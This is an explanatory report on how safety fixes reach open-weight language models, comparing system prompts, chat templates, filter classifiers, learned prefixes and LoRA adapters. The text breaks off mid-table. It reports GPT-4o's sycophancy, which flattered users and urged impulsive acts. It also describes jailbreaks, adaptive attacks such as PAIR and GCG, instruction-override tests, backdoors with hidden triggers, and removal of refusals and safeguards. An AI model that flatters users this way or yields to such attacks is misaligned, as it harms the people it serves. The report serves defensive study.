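# Should safety fixes for open-weight AI models be distributed as patches, adapters or reissued weights?

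## Open-weight models and why a fix cannot be pushed to them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a developer adjusts during training, and a large language model (a program that reads and writes text) has billions of them. Well-known open-weight families include Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Open-weight is a weaker standard than open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable releases, and none came with the account of its training data that the formal definition of open source requires. An outsider can therefore alter the weights but cannot retrain the model from the original data with a mistake left out.

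Developers and outside researchers often find flaws in open-weight models after release. A flaw is any condition or behaviour that lets a model violate a safety or security policy, whether or not harm has occurred, and a fix is anything issued after release to reduce it. A fix can be a patch, which is a small addition that leaves the weight files unchanged; an adapter, which is a small file of weight changes that an operator attaches to the model; or reissued weights, which are a full new set of files from the original developer. The developer cannot push any of these to copies already in use, because those copies are on machines that the developer does not control and mostly cannot locate.

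### What a download contains

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and its contents are typical. The file list on OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page at Hugging Face, the best-known hub (a platform that hosts models for download), included these parts in autumn 2025:

| Part | Size | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, in fifteen files | about 65 GB | The trained numbers themselves |
| Tokenizer | 27.9 MB | Cuts text into tokens, the numbered fragments that the model processes |
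| Chat template | 16.7 kB | Arranges system instructions and user messages into the format the model expects |
| Configuration | 2.1 kB | Describes the model's structure, so that software can assemble it |
| Generation settings | 177 bytes | Sets defaults for producing text, such as which tokens end an answer |
| Model card | 7.1 kB | Describes the model and its use for human readers |

The weights are by far the largest part of a model release, even after compression. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion parameters for the larger model, which would fill about 234 GB at sixteen bits each. OpenAI stored most of them at 4.25 bits instead, so the model fits on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. Storing weights at lower precision is called quantisation, and other people do it to models whose developers did not.

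The small files also affect how a model behaves. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to rank instructions by their source, so that system messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages. The chat template marks the source of each message. If someone runs the correct weights with the wrong template, the model may confuse the ranks, and OpenAI warns that the models need the proper format to perform at their best.

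These files are also much easier to repair. In the months after the first upload, contributors to the gpt-oss-120b page edited the chat template, the generation settings and the model card, but left the weight files unchanged. One edit added the tool-call marker to the signals that end an answer. Each change was a few kilobytes at most. But anyone who had saved the earlier files kept them until they or their software downloaded the new ones.

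### From developer to application

Most models reach users through intermediaries. The developer uploads the files to a hub. Other people download them and publish quantised copies, which run on smaller machines, or fine-tune the model by training it further on their own data. Application makers then build one of these versions into a product. A model made from another model's weights by fine-tuning, merging or compression is called a derivative, and it can have derivatives of its own.

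Some copies of gpt-oss-120b are made from other copies rather than directly from OpenAI's files. Red Hat AI's *gpt-oss-120b* is a direct re-upload under the software company's own account, with its own history of changes. For another *gpt-oss-120b*, an individual user, 66ton99, took a conversion by LM Studio, which makes an application for running models on personal computers, and repacked it into another file format. If OpenAI corrected its weights, the correction would reach someone running 66ton99's version only after LM Studio converted the new files, 66ton99 repacked them and that person downloaded the result. Nobody in this chain is obliged to pass on an update, and 66ton99's page recorded only 479 downloads in a month, so OpenAI is unlikely to think of its users.

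Whether a fix reaches users depends partly on the people who repackage and redistribute models. Hugging Face (2026) reported that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and that individuals and small groups who quantise, adapt and redistribute models now shape much of what ordinary users can run. By August 2026 the third-largest source of derivatives on the hub was Unsloth, an account that publishes quantised and ready-to-tune builds, according to a later Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. A fix that Unsloth did not adopt would miss many people who believe they are running the developer's model.

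Estimates of the scale of open-weight model use depend on what one counts. Hugging Face had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, but the 200 most popular models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, so repairs to those 200 would concern about half of downloads. According to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026), Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads for Qwen over six months, while Hugging Face's 2026 counts were 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Hugging Face's count for Qwen was lower than Alibaba's, at 2,045 million for the year to August, along with 151,448 derivatives, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Between 180 and 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day. Download counts do not measure the number of users, because automated systems download the same model repeatedly,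 and Hugging Face's counts exclude private deployments and copies from other platforms such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

Traffic figures come closer to actual use. Databricks, a data company, found that open-weight models' share of the tokens its business customers processed rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*). The data came from more than 10,000 organisations and was anonymised (Le Monde Informatique, 2026, *IA en entreprise*). On a similar service run by Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, the share was already 56% in August (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). The two companies have different customers, and neither figure covers models running on people's laptops.

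### A hosted model and a downloaded one

The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send their text there. In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's tests had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the version before launch seemed to like it, but some expert testers had felt something was slightly off.

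The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. This quickly reduced the effect. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. They did not have to install anything and could not choose to keep the faulty version.

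Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare this episode with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. They do not report an equivalent defect in that model, but they note that OpenAI would have had no way to recall it. Even if the company had deleted the model's page, every existing copy would have kept working. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that attackers could retrain the released models and that it would not be able to add mitigations or revoke access.

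Hosting a model also lets a developer monitor requests and cut off users, which it cannot do when people run downloaded copies on their own hardware. Anthropic, for example, screens requests to its hosted models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close an account, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

OpenAI therefore had to do some of the safety work before release. Its staff fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for biological and cyber misuse to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, and the company's safety advisers concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for "High" capability. That is a sensible test for a product that nobody can recall, but it covers only the dangers that testers had thought of by August 2025. OpenAI had no specific pre-launch test for the trouble with GPT-4o.

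Withdrawing a model still has some value. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* argues that halting downloads can slow a model's spread and that a safer replacement can make the old version obsolete sooner. But halting downloads helps less if it comes late. Hugging Face found that engagement with an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, so if someone finds a flaw in the third month, most of the people who wanted the model probably already have it.

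### Four kinds of flaw

What a fix can do depends first on where the flaw is. Four kinds of flaw come up repeatedly, and changing the weights helps much more with some than with others.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something it would normally refuse. Both hosted and downloaded models are vulnerable to jailbreaks. Further training can reduce the problem by changing the weights so that the model refuses known jailbreaks and similar prompts, though an attacker may find a new wording that works. An operator can also filter prompts before they reach the model, without changing the weights.

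A harmful default behaviour, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, appears in ordinary use with no attacker involved. This is the kind of problem that changing the weights fixes best, because training produced the behaviour and most people have no reason to bring it back, although the users in OpenAI's early trial liked the sycophantic version. Changing the model's instructions can also help, as OpenAI's Sunday-night edit did.

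A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model, usually through its training data. The model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a particular word or situation, appears in its input, and then it does what the attacker intended. Casper and colleagues point out that long supply chains make this easier, since a single participant can introduce harmful behaviour that everyone downstream inherits. If a fine-tuner planted the backdoor, users can go back to the developer's original weights. If it was already in those weights, the developer has to train it out or publish replacements, and nobody can be sure the repair worked without knowing the trigger.

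The last kind is unsafe code, either in the model's files or in the software that runs them. Some older file formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain instructions that a computer executes as soon as it opens the file. A bug in the program that loads the model can have the same result. Retraining the model doesn't fix either problem. The operator needs a clean file or an updated program, which existing software security methods can supply. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in the safetensors format, which stores numbers and no executable instructions. Hugging Face labels the files on the model's page "Safe", but the label is based on a scan for malicious code, so a model that will answer any request can receive it too.

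### Who runs the copies, and what to ask of a fix

An operator is a person or organisation that runs a copy of a model, such as a hobbyist with one computer, a bank with its own servers or a hosting firm. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosting firms, lists different companies that serve the same model on its page *OpenAI: gpt-oss-120b*. Operators of every size differ in how they respond to a fix, and three types come up repeatedly.

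An attentive operator follows the developer's announcements, tries out a fix and installs it. An inattentive operator never hears about it. Even an operator who is careful in other ways can miss a fix, because the model may have arrived inside an application or the employee who set it up may have left. Inattention seems to be common. Maor (2026) writes in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that many organisations adopt open-weight models for their cost, privacy and control without addressing the risks. A hostile operator wants the flaw and may have chosen a downloadable model for that reason.

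A voluntary fix helps attentive operators. It may also reach inattentive ones if a hosting firm or application maker installs it for them. It does not stop hostile operators, who can decline it, keep an old copy or strip out the new version's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute similarly says that anyone can disable filters and other external safeguards, but that these still protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse and give application makers something to build into products.

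Fixes are useful even though hostile operators ignore them, because much of the harm from a flaw falls on people who use a well-meaning operator's service. A sycophantic model, for example, harms the customers of a company that would gladly have replaced it. Even with jailbreaks, the attacker is often a member of the public using someone else's chatbot, and a fix installed by the chatbot's owner makes the attack harder. The same jailbreak matters much less to an attacker who holds the weights, because that person has more direct methods.

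Every form of fix therefore raises three questions. The first is whether it works. Tests should measure how often the flaw still appears with the fix in place, including when an attacker knows about the fix and tries to get round it. They should also measure how much ability the model loses and how often it refuses harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. The second is who has to install the fix, how they learn that they should, and how many others depend on them. The third is whether the fix stays in place when an operator fine-tunes the model, quantises it, merges it with another or tries to switch the fix off.

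Because OpenAI controlled the servers running GPT-4o, it could make sure that a fix was installed and stayed in place. Neither is guaranteed with a downloaded model. A fix that works well in a laboratory can remain uninstalled on nearly every machine that needs it, or an operator can install it correctly and then accidentally erase it the next time they fine-tune the model on their own documents.

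## Filters, instructions and learned prefixes

The lightest fixes change a model's input or output but not its weight files, and an operator can remove any of them in seconds. From least to most technical, they are a new system prompt, a corrected chat template, a classifier that screens prompts and answers, and a learned prefix, which is a short block of trained vectors placed before the user's input.

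### A new system prompt

Rewriting the system prompt is the fastest fix because it requires no training. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy with a late-night system prompt edit before it had restored the old version of the model. But with a downloaded model, each operator writes the system prompt or leaves it out. The developer can recommend wording in the model card or put a default in the chat template, but an operator who already has a prompt will probably keep it.

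A short instruction has a modest effect. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies learned prefixes but also tests plain safety instructions for comparison. Without an instruction, three models gave unsafe answers to about 70% of harmful requests. Adding one lowered the rate to 28% for Llama-3-8B, 40% for Gemma2-9B and 57% for Mistral-7B, but every jailbreak attack still succeeded. In a separate test of toxic language, adding "Generate safe responses" helped one model a little and made two others slightly worse. The Llama models in that test were base models, which have had little training in following instructions, so a fuller prompt on a current model would probably do better.

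The best wording also varies from model to model. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) asked several general-purpose models to sort harmful prompts from harmless ones, using either a one-line instruction or a longer one written like a policy. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 93.9% with the short instruction to 86.1% with the long one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 74.5% to 84.5%. A developer therefore has to test a revised prompt on the exact model it is meant for, and an operator should not assume it will work as well on another.

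Users can also persuade a model to break its instructions. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on its gpt-oss-safeguard models gives results for the original gpt-oss models. In one test, the system message forbade the model to say "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and the user tried to make it say so anyway. The larger model obeyed the system message in 78% of cases and the smaller in 64%. They protected a password more reliably, in 96.5% and 94.7% of cases. A system prompt is therefore a weak defence against someone trying to get round it.

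### A corrected chat template

Mistakes in the chat template can make a sound model behave badly. Google's Gemma 4 models needed several template corrections in 2026. These corrections fixed functional problems rather than safety flaws, but a safety fix in the template would be distributed the same way.

A proposed change to the 31-billion-parameter model's page on Hugging Face lists faults in the old template: it lost the model's earlier reasoning during a chain of tool calls (requests to outside programs such as a search engine), wrote unbalanced markers when the model produced two messages in a row, and crashed on an empty conversation. dougreid had already supplied a correction for a smaller model in *fix(chat_template): update SI and tool call handling*, which Google merged. A user of the 12B model reported in *Chat template may re-inject prior-turn reasoning during multi-turn tool use*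 that old reasoning came back into the conversation and could cause repetition loops.

Google also announced a broader update that fixed problems with tool calling and truncated answers. According to The Decoder's *Gemma 4 gets a stealth update that fixes tool calling bugs*, users objected that the company had kept the name "Gemma 4" instead of using something like "Gemma 4.1". Without a new number, two people running "Gemma 4" cannot easily tell whether they have the same version.

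Google's correction to its own page did not change anyone else's copy. Repackaged models usually carry the template inside the model file, so each packager has to copy the change. At Unsloth, danielhanchen (2026) added the official template update to the repackaged E4B model on 17 July, after an earlier round of changes from Google, and to the larger 12B model on 24 July. Google may have released the two updates at different times, which could explain the gap. People who had downloaded the earlier files then had to download them again, as *Critical Unsloth Gemma-4 Chat Template Updates for Tool Calling* advised.

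A user could download the right file and still get the wrong template. Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers, can download them from Hugging Face. In *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a user found that a repackaged Gemma 4 model downloaded this way came with a 159-byte template, although the model file still contained the full one. The short template handled a system instruction, a user message and an answer, but not tools, images or the model's reasoning. Hugging Face and Ollama write templates in different languages, and one reply suggested that the automatic conversion had discarded whatever it could not translate, though nobody in the thread confirmed this. The version in Ollama's own library did not seem to have the problem.

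Other software substitutes its own template. The makers of vLLM, a program that many companies use to serve models, recommend a separate Gemma 4 template. In *What is the correct chat template when serving gemma4?*, a user reported that the model's reasoning disappeared during tool calls with that template and that removing it solved the problem. The user asked whether it was safe to run the model without it. Some people had written their own templates. When one of them was asked on the Hugging Face page whether his template or Google's was better, he leaned towards Google's because Google had designed the model.

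So an operator could have downloaded the latest Gemma 4 weights and still been running a template from Google, Unsloth, Hugging Face's converter, vLLM or an unknown third party. People noticed these errors because tool calls failed visibly. If a converter dropped a default safety instruction, the model would still answer normally, and most operators would have no reason to check the template.

### Filters

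A companion classifier, or filter, is a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe. It can check prompts before they reach the main model, answers before they reach the user, or both. When someone finds a flaw, the developer can update the filter without changing the main model. A filter also keeps working when an operator fine-tunes or quantises the main model, and one filter can protect several models.

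Meta, Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Alibaba publish downloadable filters. Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems, including both filters and general-purpose models used as filters. They used 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, then 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless answers. The table gives their results for one filter from each company. The last column, which shows whether an operator can add categories of harm, comes from *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models.

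| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged | Custom categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba, 2025) | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% | No |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (OpenAI, 2025) | 89.0% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 0.0% | Yes |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 (NVIDIA, 2025) | 87.6% | 0.1% | 87.3% | 0.0% | Yes |
| Llama Guard 4 12B (Meta, 2025) | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 2.7% | No |
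| ShieldGemma 2B (Google, 2024) | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 0.0% | No |

The best of these filters are fast and good at spotting plainly harmful requests. Qwen3Guard took about a fifth of a second per prompt. But filters vary widely, and ShieldGemma missed more than four in five harmful prompts. The figures above count prompts that Qwen3Guard gives its middle label, "controversial", as harmful. If an operator lets those prompts through, Qwen3Guard's detection rate falls from 94.9% to 82.3%. The false-alarm rates are probably too low, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases.

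Developers' own tests can give quite different numbers. According to Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4, hosted by NVIDIA, the filter caught 69% of harmful English answers and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. Its detection rate was four percentage points higher than Llama Guard 3's, and its false alarm rate was three points lower.

Jailbreaks are harder to catch. Waibl and colleagues did not test the filters in the table on disguised requests, so those scores do not measure how well the filters detect them. The team instead tested five specialised jailbreak detectors, all of which raised too many false alarms. The most sensitive, Lakera Guard, caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The detectors seem to react more to a prompt's odd form than to its content. Ordinary users rarely write that way, so the false alarm rate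 in daily use would be lower.

General-purpose models did better at this task. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b, asked only whether a prompt was harmful, caught 88.2% of jailbreaks. Seventeen of the 19 systems caught fewer than half of the requests drawn as ASCII art. The tests did not include attacks spread over several messages or attacks automatically optimised against a particular filter.

The older way to update a filter is to train a new one and ask operators to download it. Meta did this three times between the first Llama Guard in 2023 and the fourth in 2025, releasing a complete new model each time. The newer way is to build a filter that reads its rules each time it runs. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes a written policy and the text to judge, then gives a verdict with its reasoning. The fix for a newly discovered kind of misuse can then be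 an extra paragraph of policy, which an operator can read, test and change.

Despite this flexibility, OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slow and expensive to run on every message. In the company's hardest internal test, the larger version gave the right label under several policies at once 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out suspicious text for a similar internal model to examine. Even so, in some recent launches this kind of safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power, a share few small operators would accept.

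Smaller filter models cost less to run. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) has four billion parameters, handles images as well as text and accepts custom policies. NVIDIA measured false alarm rates of 0.1%, 3% and 6% on three sets of harmless test questions with images. At the higher rates, a busy service would reject many legitimate requests. Step-by-step reasoning raised the filter's score under a game developer's policy from 0.72 to 0.83, but lowered it under a film producer's from 0.86 to 0.73.

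Few people seem to have installed it. None of the hosting firms connected to Hugging Face offered it, and its page recorded 7,444 downloads in a month, against more than 3 million for gpt-oss-120b. The comparison is rough, since other filters exist and one download can serve a large company. Still, people have a reason to skip a filter, because it is a second model to run and the main model works without it.

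### How a learned prefix works

A learned prefix resembles a system prompt written in numbers instead of words. A language model first converts each token of its input into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, each vector has 4,096 numbers. Ordinary instructions can only use the vectors of real tokens, whereas training can set the numbers in a learned prefix to whatever values push the model towards safer answers.

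Arif and colleagues used a prefix of 50 vectors. For Llama-2-7B, that is 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 trainable numbers, which adds roughly 0.003% to the model's total of about 6.7 billion parameters. The original weights stay frozen. The file is 4.71 MB, compared with about 13 GB for the model, and the extra vectors slow the model by about 2.5%.

The method needs a second, safer model to imitate. Call the faulty model M, the safer model S, the prefix P and a user's prompt x. Ideally, M with the prefix would assign the same probability as S to every possible next token. The researchers express this as choosing P to minimise

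average over x of KL( S(· | x) ‖ M(· | P, x) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and equals zero when they match. To calculate it, the developer needs the probabilities from both models, but many hosted models return only text. Arif and colleagues therefore approximate the goal in two stages that need only S's written answers.

The first stage is supervised training. The safer model answers each prompt, always choosing its most probable next token, which gives an answer y made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Training then adjusts the prefix so that M finds that answer more likely:

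Loss₁(P) = − Σ log M(yₜ | P, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over every token of every answer. The loss falls as M, with the prefix in place, gives a higher probability to each token that S chose. The prefix started as the vectors for a written instruction, such as "You are a helpful assistant. Generate safe responses.", and training then adjusted them. This made a large difference for toxic language, where 82% of prompts drew no toxic answer, compared with 34% from a random start.

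Imitation alone left toxicity close to where it began. The prefix had learned to produce fluent text in the style of S, but when the researchers compared safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, it favoured the safe one only about half the time. The second stage addresses this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that uses pairs of answers. For each prompt, the preferred answer a comes from S and the rejected answer b comes from M without the prefix. The loss is

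Loss₂(P) = − average of log σ(β × r)

where

r = log [ M(a | P, x) ÷ M(a | x) ] − log [ M(b | P, x) ÷ M(b | x) ]

Each fraction compares the probability of an answer with the prefix to its probability without. So r is positive when the prefix has raised the probability of the safe answer relative to the unsafe one. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the preference counts. If the prefix doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves that of the unsafe one, r is log 4, about 1.39, and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.626. Training continues to push r higher. Without the first stage, DPO also cut toxicity but made the text much less fluent.

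Bad pairs would teach the wrong lesson, so the researchers apply two filters to the training data. An automatic scorer R rates how risky each answer is, and a pair survives only if

|R(b) − R(a)| > margin and R(a) < limit

The margin removes pairs in which the two answers are about equally risky. The limit removes pairs in which the preferred answer is itself harmful, so that the prefix is not trained to produce answers that are merely less offensive. For toxicity, the margin was 0.3 and the limit 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. For harmful requests, pairs were instead filtered using yes-or-no verdicts from Llama Guard 3, and kept only if it classified the preferred answer as safe and the rejected one as unsafe.

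Training the toxicity prefix for Llama-2-7B took 1,079 examples and about 1.7 hours of GPU time. A developer could plausibly produce a similar prefix on the day someone reports a flaw, provided a model without the flaw already exists. Such a model may not exist if the flaw is a newly discovered jailbreak that works on every model.

### What the prefix achieved

The toxicity test used 120 prompts that tend to draw offensive continuations. The table shows the share of them that produced at least one toxic answer in five attempts. It also shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, as a check on general ability. Aya-23 is a multilingual model from Cohere.

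| Model | No fix | Safety instruction | Learned prefix | Safer model | MMLU, no fix | MMLU, prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 83.1% | 18.3% | 26.7% | 45.7% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.8% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 17.5% | 66.0% | 65.9% |
| Aya-23-8B | 88.3% | 90.3% | 1.7% | 7.5% | 49.4% | 44.0% |

The prefix clearly beat the written instruction and roughly matched the safer model it was trained to imitate. It also worked on a second set of prompts not used in its training, cutting Llama-2-7B's rate from 84.2% to 5.8% over 25 attempts. The two Llama models lost almost no general ability. Aya-23 lost 5.4 points overall, and its score on computer security questions fell from 66% to 52%, so a developer cannot assume that the fix will preserve a model's general ability.

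The size of the benefit is uncertain because the paper's tables give different results. With 25 attempts per prompt, patched Llama-2-7B gives toxic output on 12.5% of prompts in one table and 43% in another. The first figure is lower than the 18.3% for five attempts, although more attempts should raise the rate. Separate training runs may explain the gap. Every version is far better than no fix, but an operator could not tell from these results which rate to expect.

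For gender bias, the researchers measured how many sentences contained words such as "he" or "she", and how strongly the model leaned towards one gender when predicting the next word. The prefix almost eliminated gendered words in all three models tested. In Llama-2-7B, it cut their share from 29% of sentences to 1%, while a written instruction lowered it only to 28%. The prefix had less effect on the lean in next-word predictions. In Vicuna-13B, a 2023 chatbot built on Llama, it left the underlying association mostly in place, reducing the lean from 0.45 to 0.43, compared with 0.14 in the safer model.

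The sample answers also suggest a loss of variety. Asked to continue one sentence about a friend who likes grey and another about a friend who likes collecting, the patched Vicuna-7B gave nearly identical descriptions of a sociable person who enjoys travel. Neither answer mentioned grey or collecting.

Arif and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to be overly compliant, then tested them on 320 harmful requests. Patching reduced the rate of unsafe answers from 68–70% to zero in all three models. A model that refused everything would also score zero, and the researchers did not test whether the patched models still answered harmless requests. They reported MMLU scores only for the toxicity prefix. Llama Guard 3 both selected the training pairs and judged the final answers, so training may partly have fitted the prefix to Llama Guard 3's judgments.

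The researchers also tried adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model's responses. In one, called PAIR, another language model rewrites a request until it succeeds. They also used GCG, which searches for a string of characters that unlocks the model, and a set of ready-made jailbreak prompts. All three attacks succeeded every time on the unpatched models and never on the patched ones. But PAIR had only five attempts per request, while the paper that introduced it describes jailbreaks in twenty, and the version of GCG was simplified. The researchers leave stronger attacks as an open question. An attacker who runs the model can also delete the prefix.

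Arif and colleagues presented this work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, but the models they used date from 2023 and 2024 and have between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Unlike gpt-oss-120b, none of them reasons at length before answering. It is unknown whether 50 vectors can still steer a model through thousands of words of its own reasoning.

### One prefix per model, and one flaw per prefix

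A safer model from one family can help repair a model from another. When the researchers trained the Llama-2 prefix on answers from a safer Llama-3, Llama-2's toxic rate fell to 5.0%. It fell to 8.3% with answers from Aya-23 and to 18.3% with answers from a safer Llama-2. A developer with many models to fix can therefore use one good model to supply the training answers for all of them.

The answers transfer between models, but the researchers trained a new prefix for each model and did not try moving a finished one. The numbers in a prefix have meaning only in relation to the weights that process them, so a developer would have to publish a separate file for each model in a family, and somebody would have to check whether each file still worked on fine-tuned derivatives. A prefix is also not text, so operators cannot paste it into a settings box. Their software has to insert the vectors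 after converting the user's words into vectors, so people who use a ready-made application depend on its maker to support this.

Software patches normally accumulate, so this month's update does not undo last month's. Learned prefixes did not accumulate this way when Arif and colleagues tested them on Llama-2-7B, although the researchers conclude that prefixes for different flaws can simply be joined together. A toxicity prefix alone brought the toxic rate down to 43%, but the rate went back up to 83% when they froze that prefix and trained a second one for gender bias beside it. Training a single prefix on toxicity and then on bias, with some of the old examples mixed in, held the rate at 58%.

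Adding harmful requests as a third flaw raised the single prefix's toxic rate to 85%, though it gave safe answers to 94% of those requests. Three prefixes side by side gave safe answers to 100% of harmful requests, but their toxic rate was 93%. Averaging three separately trained prefixes into one file produced a toxic rate of 99% and safe answers to only 8% of harmful requests, slightly fewer than with no prefix. With the methods tested so far, a developer who issued a new prefix for each flaw would have to retest all the earlier repairs each time.

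## Adapters that can be attached and removed

An adapter changes a model's internal calculations and leaves the input text unchanged. Most adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which people already use to teach models new tasks with relatively little computation. Tools for sharing, loading and removing adapter files therefore exist, and a developer could publish a safety fix in the same format.

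### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. Each matrix W converts one list of numbers into another as text passes through the model. LoRA leaves W alone and adds a second matrix, which is the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA

If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The product BA has the same shape as W, so software can add the two. The number r, or rank, limits how varied the change can be. A rank-1 adapter can change a matrix's output along only one direction, by an amount that depends on the input, while a rank-16 adapter can combine sixteen directions.

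The two thin matrices hold r × (m + n) numbers, whereas W holds m × n. In Llama-2-7B, a typical matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072, less than 1% as many. The model has 32 layers, each with four matrices of that size and three larger ones that convert between lists of 4,096 and 11,008 numbers. An adapter for all of them needs

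32 × 16 × [4 × (4,096 + 4,096) + 3 × (4,096 + 11,008)] = 39,976,960 numbers

The table compares the sizes of different fixes for Llama-2-7B at two bytes per number.

| Form of fix | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Learned prefix of 50 vectors | 204,800 | 0.4 MB |
| Rank-1 adapter on two matrices per layer | 745,472 | 1.5 MB |
| Rank-16 adapter on all seven matrices per layer | about 40 million | 80 MB |
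| Full set of weights | about 6.7 billion | 13.5 GB |

Real files can be larger, possibly because they use higher precision and hold other data. Arif and colleagues' prefix, for example, was 4.71 MB. Even so, someone downloading the fix at 100 megabits per second would wait about six seconds for the rank-16 adapter and about 18 minutes for the full model.

An operator can load an adapter at run time or merge it into the model's weights. With run-time loading, A and B stay in their own file, and for each input x the software calculates Wx and B(Ax) and adds the results. This takes slightly more computing than merging, but the operator can switch the adapter off at any time, or keep one copy of the model in memory and pair it with different adapters for different customers.

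Merging adds BA to the original weights once and saves the result, W′, as new weight files. The merged model runs at the original speed and works in software that does not support adapters. But the operator has another 13.5 GB to store and pass on. The files also look like those of any other model of the same design, so the next person to download them may not know they contain a fix. Undoing the merge requires either the original weights or the adapter file, which lets software subtract BA.

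### One adapter for a whole family

A developer can train a LoRA adapter to repair its own model, but people also run models derived from it. Hugging Face listed 845 fine-tuned models and 617 adapters made from Llama-3.2-1B in January 2026, according to *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026). Han and Takahashi, of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, wanted one file that would work on as many of these as possible without further training.

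The method relies on a difference in how the model represents harmful and harmless requests. After the model reads a prompt, each layer holds a list of numbers that represents the text so far. Subtracting the average list for harmless requests from the average list for harmful ones gives a direction, and shifting a layer's numbers in that direction tends to make the model refuse.

To find the direction, Han and Takahashi start with the aligned base, which is the developer's own version of the model with its safety training intact. They feed it harmful and harmless prompts and record each layer's state at the last token before the answer begins. The model doesn't have to write any answers. For each layer they then calculate

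v = average state for harmful prompts − average state for harmless prompts

and scale v to a length of 1. The next step turns v into a change to the weights:

ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

The part in brackets measures how far the matrix's output already points along v, and λ sets how much to add. If a prompt produces an output with 5 units along v and λ is 0.2, the update raises the 5 to 6 and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. If the output has nothing along v, the update does nothing. This arithmetic is exact for the aligned base and approximate for a derivative, because the stored update comes from the base's weights.

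This is a LoRA adapter of rank 1, with B = √λ v and A = √λ vᵀW. Han and Takahashi apply it to the two matrices in each layer that write results back into the model's state. Their main version uses a separate direction for each layer and took one to two minutes to extract from about 6,000 prompts on a single V100, a graphics processor from 2017. An operator then identifies the model's family and loads the matching adapter from a library.

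### What fine-tuning had cost

Before testing the adapter, Han and Takahashi measured how far existing models had drifted. They chose 14 small models, nine from the Llama-3.2-1B family and five from the Qwen3-1.7B family, including each family's aligned base. The others included models for coding, function calling and cybersecurity, and some whose makers had deliberately removed refusals. Han and Takahashi picked the models by hand from well-documented pages, so the results do not show how common unsafe derivatives are on the hub.

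The study used 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts. About 60% of the prompts were used to find directions and 40% for testing. The benchmarks cover four things: refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, accepting harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning. Each gets a score from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Models | Safety | Cyber | Harmless requests accepted | General ability | Average |
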